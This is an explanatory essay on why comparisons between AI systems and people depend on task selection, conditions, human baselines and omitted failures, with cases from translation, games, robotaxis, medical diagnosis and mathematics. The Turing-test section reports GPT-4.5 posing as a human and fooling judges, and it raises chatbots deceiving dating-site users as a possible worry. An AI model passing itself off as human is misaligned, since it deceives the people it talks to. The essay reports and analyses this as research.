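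The three steps also apply to this evaluation. Its texts came from news, social media, speech and fiction, with educational exercises and dialogues for some languages. The organisers chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, which rules out most contracts and patents. In announcing a separate competition on terminology, WMT (2025) described general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, but specialised scientific, financial and legal translation as far from solved. A claim that AI "translates as well as professionals" would cover specialised translation too.

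The selection also worked against the machines in one respect. For news, speech and social media, the organisers kept the texts that a model predicted would be hardest to translate. If this difficulty affects machines more than people, the scores understate how well the systems compare with professionals on ordinary news.

In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) went much further in that direction. They judged the usual tests to be close to saturation and collected 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading models struggle to translate. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose the female one, but the human translator did not.

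This is adversarial selection, so a low score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how often a system fails in normal use. Zouhar and colleagues say that their examples may not be typical inputs and that they do not aim to estimate the quality a typical user would get. The benchmark is useful for finding remaining weaknesses, but it would be as wrong to cite it as evidence against machine translation in general as it was to cite newstest2017 in its favour.

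For general text in widely used languages, the best systems now often match or beat agency translators. The evidence for specialist documents is weaker, and some languages still lack usable machine translation. The 2025 evaluation did not include Chinese to English, so it did not directly retest Microsoft's original claim.

### Games under reduced rules

A game has a written rulebook, so readers can more easily see what a test left out. They can also follow what happened as developers put the missing parts back.

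Dota 2 is a computer game for two teams of five, in which each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. In June 2018 OpenAI announced that its OpenAI Five system had begun to defeat amateur teams. Both sides had to use the same five heroes, out of more than a hundred in the game. The rules also banned invisibility, several items, the devices that players place to watch parts of the map, and fights with Roshan, a powerful monster that gives large rewards when defeated.

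OpenAI lifted most of these bans within weeks and widened the pool to 18 heroes. In August the system won two of three games against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals, and lost the third after the audience had picked its heroes. Later that month it lost both games against professionals at The International, the game's world championship. By then OpenAI had removed another concession, which gave each team five invulnerable couriers to deliver items. The opponents were also stronger, so the defeats don't show how much the rule change hurt the system's play.

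In April 2019 a version with about eight times as much training beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the match was still limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI then opened the system to the public under these rules, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games.

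Seventeen heroes are 15% of the heroes in Dota 2, but they allow only about one in 4.6 billion of the possible match-ups between two teams of five different heroes. Neither figure is the true coverage, because players choose some heroes far more often than others.

In *How to Train Your OpenAI Five* (2019), OpenAI reported that it had tried training with a larger pool of up to 25 heroes. After several weeks, play with the added heroes had reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional standard before the match with OG. The hero limit therefore made a real difference to the 2019 result. It is unknown whether more training would have made the limit unnecessary, because OpenAI ended the project without playing the full game.

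In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. Every game was on the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. TLO normally played another race, so the restriction handicapped him too. AlphaStar could also take in everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around. A newer version that had to use the camera lost a live game to MaNa that month, although one game is very little evidence.

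DeepMind lifted these restrictions during the year. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that played all three races through a camera view, with tighter limits on how fast it could act. It played against people on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all at the level of Grandmaster, the highest league.

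AlphaStar's ten early wins did not establish that it was strong at StarCraft II as a whole. It did turn out to be strong overall, though more so with some races than others.

### Driverless cars and declared limits

Developers of driverless cars state in advance the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including the roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are called the operational design domain. A company that reports its safety record within those limits is not exaggerating, but it is difficult to find the right human record to compare it with.

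Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). The choice of which drivers count as comparable matters a great deal, because people have more crashes per mile on city streets than on freeways, since city streets have junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

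Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and that they drive equally far on each. A driverless fleet that stays on city streets and has two injury crashes per million miles appears 20% safer than people when compared with their overall average of 2.5, but it is 50% safer than people driving on the same streets.

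Suppose another fleet also has two crashes per million miles, but drives 80% of its miles on freeways. It too looks 20% safer than the human average of 2.5. But people driving that mix of roads would have 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 crashes per million miles, so this fleet's crash rate is 25% higher than theirs.

The general rule is to weight the human rates by the fleet's own mileage:

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

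Here hₖ is the human crash rate on road type k, and wₖ is the share of the fleet's miles on that type. Road types can be defined as narrowly as the data allow. For example, a taxi fleet spends much of its time in busy districts, so even a city-wide human average may be too low. The comparison must also adjust for time of day and weather, and the human and fleet rates must count the same kinds of crash.

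Waymo's reported advantage could survive fairly poor matching between its driving and the human driving it is compared with. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, their rate is 18% of the human rate, so the human rate would have to be overstated by a factor of about 5.6 for the advantage to disappear. A smaller error could still change the 82% figure considerably.

In November 2026, the domain in which Waymo's driverless cars operate shrank. On November 11, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

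The suspension leaves the safety record on city streets intact, but it shows that "freeways" is too broad a category in a list of inputs. Handling a lane blocked by a police car is a different problem from driving at a steady speed on an open road. Human drivers also encounter such closures, and most understand what a police car blocking the way means. An injury rate would not have revealed the weakness, because Waymo says no one was injured in these incidents. To claim that its cars match people on freeways, Waymo would need a freeway record that included closures, and a human record from the same roads.

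## Checking the scenarios, the conditions and the people compared

California had allowed Waymo's cars on freeways, but several of them handled a construction closure badly. A test can be narrow in the same way. It may use real patients' records and still be a poor guide to performance in an ordinary clinic, because its designers also decide which patients to include, what to tell the doctors and the AI, how much time to allow, what anyone may look up and which doctors to recruit.

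Readers can check these choices by comparing the test with how people normally do the work and asking whether each difference helps the AI or the people. Medical diagnosis is a good example because researchers have often tested AI against doctors and usually describe the conditions.

### Microsoft's test on published cases

In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced a system whose diagnostic accuracy was more than four times that of a group of experienced physicians. The underlying paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) into interactive exercises.

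Each exercise began with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI could then ask questions, order tests and, when ready, commit to a single diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answered the questions and supplied the test results, making up plausible ones for tests the original article did not mention. Another model graded the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another watches the cost.

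| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The NEJM chooses difficult and instructive cases. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a serious disease, and a program detects eight of them but raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. It would flag about 58 people, about 50 of whom would not have the disease. If the program were tested only on the ten sick patients, it would score 80% and the test would include none of the false alarms.

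Such puzzling cases are also rare. If they make up 1% of a clinic's patients, a 60-point lead on them adds only 0.6 points to the AI's lead across all patients. Results on the other 99% could easily raise or lower the overall lead by more than that.

The physicians also could not use search engines, language models or any other online source. This restriction was sensible, since the NEJM cases and their answers are on the internet and the researchers wanted to measure what physicians could do unaided. But doctors normally look things up and ask colleagues. The physicians had no time limit, although the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

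The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, with 17 working in primary care and four in hospitals. Generalists would often refer patients like these to a specialist. Microsoft's announcement describes the cases as "often requiring multiple specialists and diagnostic tests to reach a definitive diagnosis". The 19.9% therefore measures how often generalists working alone and from memory solve cases they would usually refer.

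One difference worked against the AI. Its headline scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians attempted only the 56 newest, on which the AI systems tended to do better. Most of those 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have succeeded by reproducing memorised answers.

### When the physicians could look things up

Microsoft's researchers published a new version of the study in Science in October 2026. This time Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, rather than four times. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives the scores under different conditions:

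| Cases and conditions | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, physicians without references | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| NEJM cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% | 47 |
| Patients admitted through emergency departments | 47% | 80% | 33 |

If the physicians with and without references were otherwise comparable, the ban on looking things up accounted for 14 of the 61 points. The choice of cases also mattered, because the physicians did much better on the emergency patients than on the NEJM cases, while the AI scored only three points lower. The NEJM cases were evidently much harder for generalists than for the AI.

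The AI was 3.7 times as accurate as the physicians under the conditions in the first row, 2.3 times in the second and 1.7 times in the third. A company could put any of these ratios in a headline. Even the smallest is a large advantage, and the restrictions did not create it.

As 박 notes, citing TechCrunch, specialists or teams would usually handle such difficult cases, but neither took part. Patients admitted to hospital are also sicker than most people who visit a doctor. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would fare any better. Microsoft has arranged research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could begin to answer that question.

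### The argument over AI and doctors

The boldest recent claim about AI and doctors came in August 2026, in an essay in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA). *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors, reviews research published since January 2024. It concludes that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks:

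- getting relevant information from patients
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic disease

The essay also argues that AI alone will do better than a doctor working with AI. Emanuel says doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule the AI's recommendations (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). This is the essay's most important argument, because many people assume that having a doctor check the AI's work can only help.

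There is evidence for it. A comment article in Nature Medicine, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), includes a table of eight studies comparing AI with physicians. The AI scored higher on the main measures in all eight. Three also tested physicians who had the AI's help:

| Task | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
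| Decisions about treatment and care, five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Including the right answer in a list of ten diagnoses, 302 NEJM cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI help improved the physicians' scores in each study, but they still did no better than the AI alone. The difference in the second row is negligible, and the first two rows are based on 11 cases in total. The studies used GPT-4 and a version of Google's PaLM 2, both now very old. Newer models would probably score higher alone, and doctors who use AI every day may have become better at judging when to trust it.

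*American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming Doctors* (Landymore, 2026) reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected to the essay's evidence, saying that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion. Whyte also made the broader point that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

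Whyte is right that much of the evidence is simulated. Seven of the eight studies in the Nature Medicine table relied on written cases, patient actors or a simulated hospital system, although one of these was also a randomized, double-blind trial with actors. The eighth included 76 real emergency patients, for whom OpenAI's o1 model gave a second opinion based on text. It named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients.

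Whyte's best evidence concerns the people who supply information to the chatbots. Landymore reports that Whyte pointed to research published in February in which most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from chatbots. This was probably *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized study that UCSF's *Editor's Pick* also discusses. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the written scenarios directly. Members of the public who had to describe the scenarios to the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without the chatbots.

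In Microsoft's test, a language model played the patient and answered questions in clinical language. Someone who typed "my chest feels funny" would give the system much less information. The result for the public came from older models, and a system that asks better questions might recover most of the lost performance. But a test that supplies clear, accurate answers can't measure that recovery.

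Better decisions may also fail to improve patients' health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, distinguishes the process of care from its outcome. In a trial in Kenya, AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

The essay legitimately limits its main conclusion to "cognitive medical functions". It is also cautious about timing. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its forecast is that superior autonomous AI will be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". But the question in its title is about "the Best Medical Care", which also includes examining patients, winning their trust and making sure they take their medicine. The essay's evidence for the five tasks is fairly strong, but most of the studies in the table tested none of these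 other activities.

### What a better medical test would include

According to the Nature Medicine article, AI's clinical reasoning is advancing rapidly, but this does not establish that it is safe or effective in the care of real patients. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) summarises the article as calling for AI systems to undergo standardised, task-based tests that reflect the complexity of clinical work before hospitals deploy them.

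The strongest argument for new tests is that success on one kind of medical test does not guarantee success on another. The article describes SCT-Bench, which checks whether a model changes its opinion appropriately when new and conflicting information arrives. A model with a near-perfect score on multiple-choice questions may do poorly on it. Another benchmark, NOHARM, used 100 real requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice. The 31 models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on other benchmarks.

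The 22.2% comes from the worst-performing model. NOHARM also found that the best models gave safer recommendations than generalist physicians. That strengthens Emanuel's case, although the comparison is again with generalists on questions meant for specialists.

Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue for scoring a system's reasoning, the safety of its steps and its use of resources, as well as its final answer. Microsoft's researchers had already done part of this by counting costs. If costs weren't counted, a program could raise its score by ordering every available test, which no hospital would permit.

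### Passing for human in five minutes

In the best-known test of machine intelligence, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950, predicted that machines would eventually fool an average judge 30% of the time after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen kept the five-minute limit in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges were students and paid online participants. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang, the judges picked it as the human in 73% of conversations, more often than they picked the real person. When the researchers left out the persona, the judges picked it in only 36%.

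The time limit probably matters a great deal. If every reply gave the judge an independent 5% chance of spotting the machine, it would still be undetected 66% of the time after eight replies (0.95⁸), but less than 2% of the time after 80. Real conversations are less regular, and a judge might learn nothing after the first few minutes. Still, a five-minute result is weak evidence of whether a model could pass as a colleague for a month.

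A study published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026 tested a much wider range of behaviour. It involved 72,191 tests across six tasks, with 636 people and 37 AI agents. Whether an AI could pass for human depended on the task and on the judge.

An AI program can also act as the judge. In an earlier study, *Human or Machine?* (2022), Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues also used six tasks, which included holding a conversation, captioning pictures and predicting where people would look in an image. They asked both people and simple AI programs to judge whether each answer came from a human, and the programs were better at it. A program trained on many captions can pick up slight differences in wording or length that are hard for a person to notice in a single caption.

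The right judge depends on the claim. If the worry is that chatbots will deceive people on a dating site, ordinary users should judge, and whether a program can detect the chatbot doesn't matter. If someone claims that an AI behaves just as people do, perhaps because a company wants to replace survey respondents with it, then a difference that only a program can detect is evidence against the claim. In both cases, success at conversation should not substitute for results on the other five tasks.

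### Contests of four hours and two weeks

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs programming contests on problems such as planning delivery routes. These problems have no known perfect solution, so entrants compete to find the best one they can. Some contests last four hours and others a week or more.

The benchmark *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 of these problems. Because thousands of people had entered the original contests, the researchers could place an AI on the same rating scale as the human competitors. One AI earned a rating in the top 11.8%, but it did well in the short contests and poorly in the long ones, a difference hidden by the single rating.

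As with the translation company's news and contracts, the overall figure depends on the mix of tasks. If a program beats 95% of entrants in short contests and 60% in long ones, it beats 86% on average when there are three short contests for every long one, but only 69% when the proportions are reversed. For anyone hiring a programmer for a two-week project, the 60% is the relevant figure, rather than either average.

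AtCoder's rating system for these contests gives the most weight to an entrant's best results, and a bad result does not lower the rating. This encourages people to keep entering, but it also overstates the ability of a program that does very well on some problems and badly on others. The program's average result across all the problems is a better guide to how it will do on the next one.

Changing only the time available had a similar effect on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both human experts and AI agents have attempted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each had two hours. When each had 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. An agent can write and test many programs while a person is still reading the instructions, but the people made better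 use of the extra time.

Those results describe systems from 2024 and 2025, and the time limit at which people overtake AI has almost certainly moved since, given how fast time horizons have grown. In July 2025, a system from OpenAI finished second to one human in a ten-hour AtCoder final. A claim that AI can program as well as people should still state the time limit, and preferably give separate results for several limits.

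### How much the choice of people matters

Human baselines can vary widely depending on who is tested, even when the tasks and conditions are fixed. MIRA, a medical AI agent, worked through simulated emergency cases based on real hospital records. Huxiu's *自主医疗AI智能体MIRA实现端到端诊疗闭环，诊断准确率优于人类医师* (2026) reports that MIRA's average accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for certified physicians and 71.1% for junior doctors on rotation. Its lead was therefore 9.7 or 16.7 percentage points, depending on which doctors it was compared with. On pancreatic cancer, it only matched the specialists. The cases covered just eight diagnoses, so neither lead applies to emergency medicine as a whole.

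A large human sample does not help if it contains the wrong people. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) had an AI manage virtual patients in four emergency scenarios and compared its performance with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and with one expert emergency physician. The paper found that the AI could work as a competent virtual physician, stabilising patients and solving complex cases from text, sound and images. The student data allow a precise comparison with students, but the expert comparison depends on one person, who may be better or worse than most emergency physicians.

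Scores can vary widely even within one profession. In Microsoft's 2025 study, the best of the 21 physicians diagnosed 41% of cases correctly, about twice the average. If physicians' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 21 physicians would have a standard error of 8/√21, or 1.7 points. With three physicians, which is closer to the sample size in many tests of AI, the standard error would be 4.6 points.

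Wei, Paskov and colleagues examined 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), which also offers a reporting checklist. They concluded that most were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm conclusions about whether AI or people did better. The common faults were basic ones:

- samples that were too small
- participants whom the researchers had chosen mainly because they were easy to recruit
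- averages without any estimate of their uncertainty
- too little information about who took part and what instructions they received

The choice of human participants can distort the comparison in either direction. Poorly paid participants who rush through a test lower the human baseline and make the AI look better. Researchers who take the test themselves may know the material unusually well, which raises the baseline. Readers can't correct for either effect without knowing who took part.

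### Experts or ordinary adults

To test whether an AI has the broad abilities of a typical adult, researchers need a sample that resembles the adult population. A sample of experts would set the bar too high. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a sample of adults, but even that would leave out the large part of the world's population without an upper secondary education.

Romero and colleagues tried in February 2026 to cover everyone. They place tasks on scales for abilities such as reasoning, comprehension and knowledge. Each level represents the share of the world's population that could succeed at a task:

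p = B^(−L)

Here p is the share of people who would succeed, L is the level and B is a number the researchers estimate for each scale. If B were 10, one person in ten could do a task at level 1 and one in a thousand could do a task at level 3. An AI's level would then mean the same thing on different tests of that ability, even if schoolchildren had taken one test and adults another.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues had results from international school tests and several studies of reasoning, and used language models to estimate how the wider population would have done. The method is ingenious, and they checked some of the estimates against groups with known results. But part of the human baseline then comes from AI models, which may have much less information about people who rarely appear in written records.

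A population scale is also a poor guide to skilled work. Most adults can't read a heart tracing or translate English news into German, so a system could beat the average person at either and still be useless to a hospital or a publisher. For a claim about a job, the right comparison is with the people who would otherwise do it, using their usual tools and help. They need not be leading experts. An AI that performs as well as a typical family doctor could be valuable in a town with no doctor, even if it falls short of a professor of medicine.

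The people compared with the AI also need expertise that matches the task. The physicians in Microsoft's 2025 study were experts by most standards, but not the ones who would normally solve an NEJM case. A claim that AI can support isolated generalists requires a comparison with generalists who have their usual references, while a claim that it can replace a major hospital's diagnostic service requires a comparison with that hospital's specialists working as a team.

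## Finding the failures that were left out of the score

Two research teams can test the same AI on the same tasks against the same people and still publish different scores, because they count different results. The translation company left out 30 passages for which its system returned nothing. If each blank had received the lowest rating, 1 out of 5, the system's average over all 430 passages would have been 4.0 instead of 4.2. The system would then no longer have tied with the freelancers, unless they also did worse on those 30 passages.

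| What drops out of the score | The trace it usually leaves in a paper |
|---|---|
| Inputs that the system declines | Accuracy "on attempted questions", an abstention rate, or fewer answers than questions |
| Unreadable inputs that someone removes beforehand | The words "gradable", "valid" or "after quality control", or a flow chart that ends with a smaller total than it began with |
| Runs that crash or time out | A blank cell, a footnote about a technical issue, or a total that is slightly too small |
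| All but the best of several attempts | "Best of 8", "pass@8" (solved at least once in eight tries) or "solved in any attempt" |
| Tasks that someone deletes as faulty | A version number, a "verified" subset, or a different number of tasks from the original benchmark |
| Attempts that nobody publishes | Often none, apart from a list of successes with no total |

A reader can quickly check for missing results by multiplying the number of tasks, systems and attempts per task, then comparing the product with the number of grades reported. If four systems each try ten problems once and the paper reports 39 grades, one result is missing. Unpublished attempts are harder to find, because the paper's totals will add up without them.

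### Declining the hard cases

In selective prediction, a system can decline some inputs, and its score covers only those it answers. Usually the system estimates its confidence in each answer, and the developers choose a threshold below which it declines. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs answered. It also lowers the error rate on those answers if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

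Suppose a program and a group of doctors examine the same 1,000 eye photographs for signs of disease. These invented results are grouped by the program's confidence:

| Program's confidence | Photographs | Program's errors | Doctors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 5 | 15 |
| Fairly high | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| Low | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| Very low | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 55 |

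If both must answer every case, the program is wrong 7.0% of the time and the doctors 5.5%. The developers can change the comparison by letting the program decline the cases in the lower rows:

| Photographs the program answers | Program's error rate | Doctors' error rate on the same photographs | Overall error rate if doctors take the declined cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
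| 950 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

At 95% coverage, the doctors made fewer errors than the program on the 950 photographs that both answered. A careless comparison could still make the program look more accurate by setting its 5.3% error rate on those photographs beside the doctors' 5.5% on all 1,000. The doctors' rate is higher only because it includes the 50 hardest cases.

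At 80% coverage the program really is more accurate than the doctors on the photographs it accepts, and its developers are entitled to say so. But 200 patients still need a result. If doctors take those cases, the overall error rate is

E = c·e_AI + (1 − c)·e_H

where c is coverage, e_AI is the program's error rate on the cases it answers and e_H is the doctors' error rate on the cases it declines. Here that is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 4.5%, which is better than either the doctors or the program managed alone. Coverage of 50% gives the same error rate but leaves the doctors with 500 photographs to read instead of 200, so a hospital short of doctors would prefer 80%.

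The calculation assumes that doctors are as accurate when they see only difficult photographs as they were when easy ones were mixed in, which a hospital would have to test.

### Unreadable photographs of the eye

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google published *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, in which an algorithm performed about as well as ophthalmologists. The larger of its two test sets contained 9,963 photographs, but the main comparison left out the 12% that were not fully gradable. On the remaining 8,788, at one setting, the algorithm detected 90.3% of the cases that needed a referral and correctly cleared 98.1% of the others.

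The effect of leaving out 12% depends on what a clinic does with an unreadable photograph. If the clinic refers these patients to a specialist, and healthy patients have unreadable photographs as often as anyone else, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared falls from 98.1% to about 86%. If the clinic sends these patients home, the share of disease detected falls from 90.3% to about 80%. The drop in detection would probably be larger in practice, since cataracts blur the photographs and are common among people with diabetes.

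Google's system then went into use at 11 clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, report that it rejected 393 of the first 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they thought were readable, which suggests that some of these photographs were harder for the AI than for people.

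More recent field results are very good, but they also leave out some patients. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant and colleagues, 2025) checked a sample of patients whom 45 sites in southern India had screened with Google's algorithm. The algorithm detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly classified 96.4% of the other patients. Only 3,941 of the 4,537 patients in the sample had gradable photographs, so those percentages don't cover the remaining 13%.

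### Crashes, retries and deleted tasks

When a run crashes, testers can count it as a failure, leave it out or try again, though their software may do one of these automatically. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a program in which three language models check each attempted proof. In one case the Gemini and GPT checkers found real errors, while the call to the Claude checker ended in a technical fault. The program recorded all three results as rejections, so its data show a unanimous rejection even though only two checkers had rejected the proof.

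Leaving out runs that time out can inflate a score, because systems are more likely to time out on hard tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models often failed to return answers to a set of visual puzzles at their highest reasoning setting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published the partial results but sensibly kept them off its leaderboard. A timeout is a failure if the claim is about a product that people will rely on, but an outage at the model's hosting company is closer to missing data if the claim is about which problems a method can solve.

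Repeated attempts can raise a score a great deal. If a system has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system never solves half the tasks in a benchmark and solves each of the others 40% of the time, its average over single attempts is 20%. Its best-of-eight score is 49%, because it will almost certainly solve each of the easier tasks at least once. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the stricter practice, in which a model typically attempts each task eight times and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

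A best-of-eight score is fair if the system can tell which attempt succeeded, for example by having a computer check each proof, and if the report includes the cost of all eight. If a person picks the winner, that person's judgement is part of the result. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses this kind of selection. In February the company ran an unreleased model on ten research problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on questions they have solved but not published. OpenAI judged at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct. For some problems it had presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment", and its staff had sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy. OpenAI had also thought a proof of another problem was probably right, but changed its mind after mathematicians discussed it. It published all ten attempts,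 so readers could examine the failures.

Deleting faulty tasks is often necessary. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that another benchmark of unsolved problems dropped two of them in July 2026 because the programs that checked the answers could not reliably recognise a correct one. That benchmark's developers estimate that 10 to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system might score only 60%. Deletion becomes suspect when developers look for faults only in the tasks their own system failed and not in those it passed.

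### Successes without a total

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in the language Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

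This shows that AI can help produce a result of that importance, but it does not give a success rate, which requires a fixed list of problems.

Most of the well-known mathematical successes come with no such list. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not", and describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". In August 2026, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems, with proofs in Lean (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its system's success rate was 100% if it tried only those ten problems, but 1% if it tried a thousand. The rate doesn't matter to a mathematician who wants to use one of the results, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to spend money on having the system try another problem.

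Sometimes the count of successes is also wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers.

Adamczewski and Bloom report how many problems of this kind AI systems attempted, as well as how many they solved. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose some of the most interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026, which were written as 68 conjectures in Lean. Five AI systems each had one attempt at every conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

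An earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then written in Lean. It resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. This isn't the share of whole problems solved, because the nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously settled only four of those. The rest were variants, separate parts or questions whose wording was open to interpretation.

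These low rates are compatible with the famous successes. Bloom chose problems that had mostly resisted years of effort by mathematicians, and $300 is a small budget for one of them. A model may also find a correct argument and fail to express it in Lean. The 3% is one system's result on a particular list with a particular budget, and a later model or a larger budget could quickly change it.

### First Proof, with all ten problems counted

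The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, had ten problems but no formal grading. Anyone could enter, and organisers often couldn't tell how much a mathematician had helped. The number of problems solved is uncertain. The Harvard Mathematics Department puts it at "at least six" across all the systems. The mathematician Daniel Litt guessed "maybe eight" in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, and added that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

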